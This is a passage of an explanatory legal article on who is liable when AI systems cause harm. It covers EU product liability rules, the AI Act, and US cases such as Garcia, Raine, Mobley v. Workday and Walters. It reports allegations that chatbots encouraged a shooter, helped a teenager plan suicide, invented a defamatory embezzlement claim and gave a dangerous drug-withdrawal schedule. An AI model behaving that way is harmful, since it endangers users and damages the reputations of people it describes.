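| Training | Developer | It made an unsafe design choice | Causation, because the developer holds the records |
| Weights | Developer | It released the model without enough precautions | Causation, because other people alter and use the model |
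| Deployment | Deployer or vendor | It used the model without proper checks | Breach, if it reasonably trusted its supplier |
| Outputs | The company running the service | The answer was false, dangerous or infringing | Fault, or whether the user caused the harm |

Developers tend to dispute duty and causation. In a Florida suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

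### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends these rules to software, and Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

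A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because companies hold most of the evidence about this, the Directive makes proof easier:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
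- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. But the claimant doesn't have to say whether the defect came from the data, the training or the filters, because the question is whether the product as a whole was safe.

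AI companies may have a good argument that bad advice isn't a defect, because the Directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on a sore joint for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. A chatbot company could argue that the ruling also covers its answers. The comparison seems weak, because a newspaper only carries a columnist's advice while a chatbot's function is to produce answers, but no court has settled the question under the new Directive.

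The Directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Privacy breaches and discrimination don't count by themselves, although people can still claim for them under laws such as the GDPR and equality law. So the rejected job applicant can't use the Directive, however biased the tool was. The woman whose address a chatbot revealed can't use it for the leak alone. If her former partner found and injured her, she would have a recognized loss, but the company would argue that he caused the injury.

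The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped people like the job applicant bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claimants now depend on national rules of proof, which differ between countries.

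### When a company that adapts a model takes over the duties

Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't modify. This defense is easier to use for a car with new brakes than for a fine-tuned model, which has no separate parts.

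The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, that company is liable for defects in it. It's unclear how many open-weight models qualify, because some licenses restrict how the model is used and most developers withhold the training code. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may also be acting commercially.

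The AI Act is a separate matter, since it decides who has to follow safety rules and doesn't itself give victims compensation. (A breach of those rules can still help a victim establish a defect.) Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes over the developer's duties for the model only above the one-third limit on computing power. For high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, there is no such limit. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

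- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

An employer that instructs a general chatbot to rank job applicants could take on a provider's duties without changing the model's weights. A company that retrains the same model to write poetry, using a quarter of the original computing power, would take on none of the developer's duties. This makes sense if the danger comes from the use, but it can surprise an employer that thinks it only wrote a prompt. When the employer does take on a provider's duties, the original provider has to cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

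### Chatbots as defective products in the United States

US courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on a publisher's mushroom guide and ate poisonous mushrooms. People who sue chatbot companies therefore try to show that the defect is in the design of the service, not in what it wrote.

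Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, at an early stage of the case, the judge let product liability claims go ahead (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). The ruling treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations.

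The judge also let the claims against Google continue, on the theory that it had supplied a component of the service. That theory would have extended liability well upstream, but Google denied any part in designing or managing Character.AI's model, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). The companies then agreed in principle to settle this suit and those of several other families. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The federal court dismissed *Garcia* in January 2026, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

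In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the parents of a teenager, Adam Raine, allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide, and they claim both defective design and failure to warn. Part of the argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denies responsibility. ThePrint reports that the family's lawyer complained that the company was blaming Adam for breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

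In February 2026 a California court put twelve cases against OpenAI under common management, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's list in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes *Raine*. More suits have followed, including eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

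According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, US courts ask whether a particular feature works like a traditional product component or safety mechanism, rather than whether software in general is a product. This approach favors claims about missing age checks or warnings over claims by someone harmed by one wrong answer from a service with sensible safeguards.

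### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and didn't get any of them. Once, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50. He sued Workday, which argued that it was only a software vendor and that discrimination law covers employers.

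In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case against Workday proceed. The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Workday's customers had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting applicants. Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it wouldn't know, so they wouldn't have discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor weren't covered either, nobody would be liable.

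Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by age and rejects the older ones. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its software doesn't take part in the decision. Agent status depends on which company performs the employer's function, so a vendor could be liable for how its tool screens people even if the bias began in the web pages a developer trained its model on. Lin did dismiss the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them.

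In June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that under California law Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were also liable. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, people who live outside the state can use that law, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

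Proving the case is harder. In May 2026 another judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. On November 10 Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. Its main arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), were that two different companies built the three features in dispute, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that for most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim there is no evidence that any feature scored them.

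Workday also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison proves little, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. Comparing the rates of these outcomes for older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers would be much more informative, but the data Workday handed over doesn't include age. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

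### False statements, hosts and users

Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. In the United States, the victim has to show that somebody else received the statement and that the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to show that the defendant was careless, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

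The best-known US ruling on a chatbot is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist hadn't believed the answer, ChatGPT warned users about errors, and Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss. A claim about an output therefore depends partly on what the company did earlier, such as how it tested the model. A victim would have a much better case if the company had ignored their complaint and they had lost a job over the statement.

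Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts ChatGPT's false accusation on a social network, the law protects the network but not the user. It probably doesn't protect the company that runs the chatbot, because it excludes anyone who helped create the content, even in part. The company would have its best argument when an answer only quotes a retrieved web page. A site that hosts other people's open-weight models could also argue that somebody else provided the files, though the law's drafters didn't have such files in mind.

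Section 230 doesn't apply to copyright, but the Supreme Court limited copyright liability for users' conduct in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026. Music companies had sued an internet provider over its customers' piracy. Under the ruling, a company is liable for contributing to someone else's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or its service is "tailored to that infringement", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Knowing that some customers infringe isn't enough. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, thinks the ruling could affect generative AI services.

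Whether an AI service is tailored to infringement should matter most when the user counts as the one who made the copy. A general chatbot has many lawful uses, so an author will rarely be able to show this. Authors in US courts therefore have a stronger reason to argue that the AI company made the copy itself, as the Munich court held about Suno. Developers of open-weight models benefit more from this test. They don't run the model for users, so an author can hardly argue that the developer made the infringing output.

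### One injury and four possible defendants

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a developer publishes a model's weights for free. A startup fine-tunes the model on medical questions and sells it as a medication assistant, and a clinic offers the assistant in its app. A patient with epilepsy wants to stop taking a drug, and her brother asks the app how. It gives a schedule that is far too fast. She follows it, has a seizure and falls, and the injury costs her €200,000 in care and lost income. (A real family sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off anti-seizure medication for their daughter, who died, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports.)

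If all of this happens in the EU, her claims would look like this:

| Defendant | Best claim | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Defective product, if it released the weights commercially | The open-source exemption, or proof that the startup's changes caused the defect |
| Startup | Defective product, as the company that adapted and sold the model | The argument that advice is only information, or a lack of money |
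| Clinic | Negligence, because no clinician checked the schedule, and defective product if it offers the assistant under its own name | The clinic may have reasonably trusted the startup |
| Brother | Negligence | Trusting a clinic's app is probably reasonable, and he may have no money |

The startup is the obvious defendant. Open weights also make it easier to find out whether the startup or the developer created the defect, because her expert can download the original model and ask it the same question a few hundred times. If the original gives a safe schedule or refuses, and the startup's version gives the dangerous one, the adaptation probably caused the defect. With closed weights, she would need a court order to make the same comparison.

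Suppose the startup is bankrupt. If the clinic offered the assistant under its own name, the Directive makes each company liable for the whole amount, so she can collect the full €200,000 from the clinic. Under a rule like Colorado's, which divides liability by fault, she would collect €60,000 if the startup were found 70% to blame. Her brother's mistake wouldn't reduce what the companies owe under the Directive, but her own might, for instance if she ignored a clear warning to see a doctor first.

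She would be worst off if her brother had downloaded the developer's model and run it at home. There would be no startup or clinic to sue, and if the exemption protects the developer, nobody with money would be liable.

### Upstream or downstream?

The strongest arguments for holding developers liable are that they have the training records needed as proof and that large developers can pay damages. When a flaw passes to every customer, the developer is also often the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. And when many parties contribute to a product, being able to sue one well-known developer saves the victim from suing all of them.

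If the developer were liable, it would pay for a clinic's decision to skip a doctor's check, and the clinic would have less reason to do the check. Deployers also usually have a contract with their users or a professional duty of care.

Making developers liable for injuries caused by products built on their models has a serious drawback for open models. Suppose 10,000 companies build on a free model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an injury that costs €500,000. The expected total is ten injuries and €5 million a year. A developer that earns nothing from the downloads would probably stop publishing weights if it had to pay for those injuries, whereas each company could cover its own expected cost of €500 a year through its prices or insurance. But a developer that never pays has less reason to test a model before releasing it.

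The EU's approach, which puts most of the liability on whoever turns the open model into a commercial product, therefore seems reasonable for ordinary injuries. It is much less convincing for dangerous capabilities, because the person who misuses the model may be impossible to find and no company's insurance would cover the damage. It also works only if small companies can pay. If the startup has €50,000 and no insurance, the patient can recover at most a quarter of her loss from it. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance for this reason, and lawmakers could require the same of companies that sell medical AI.
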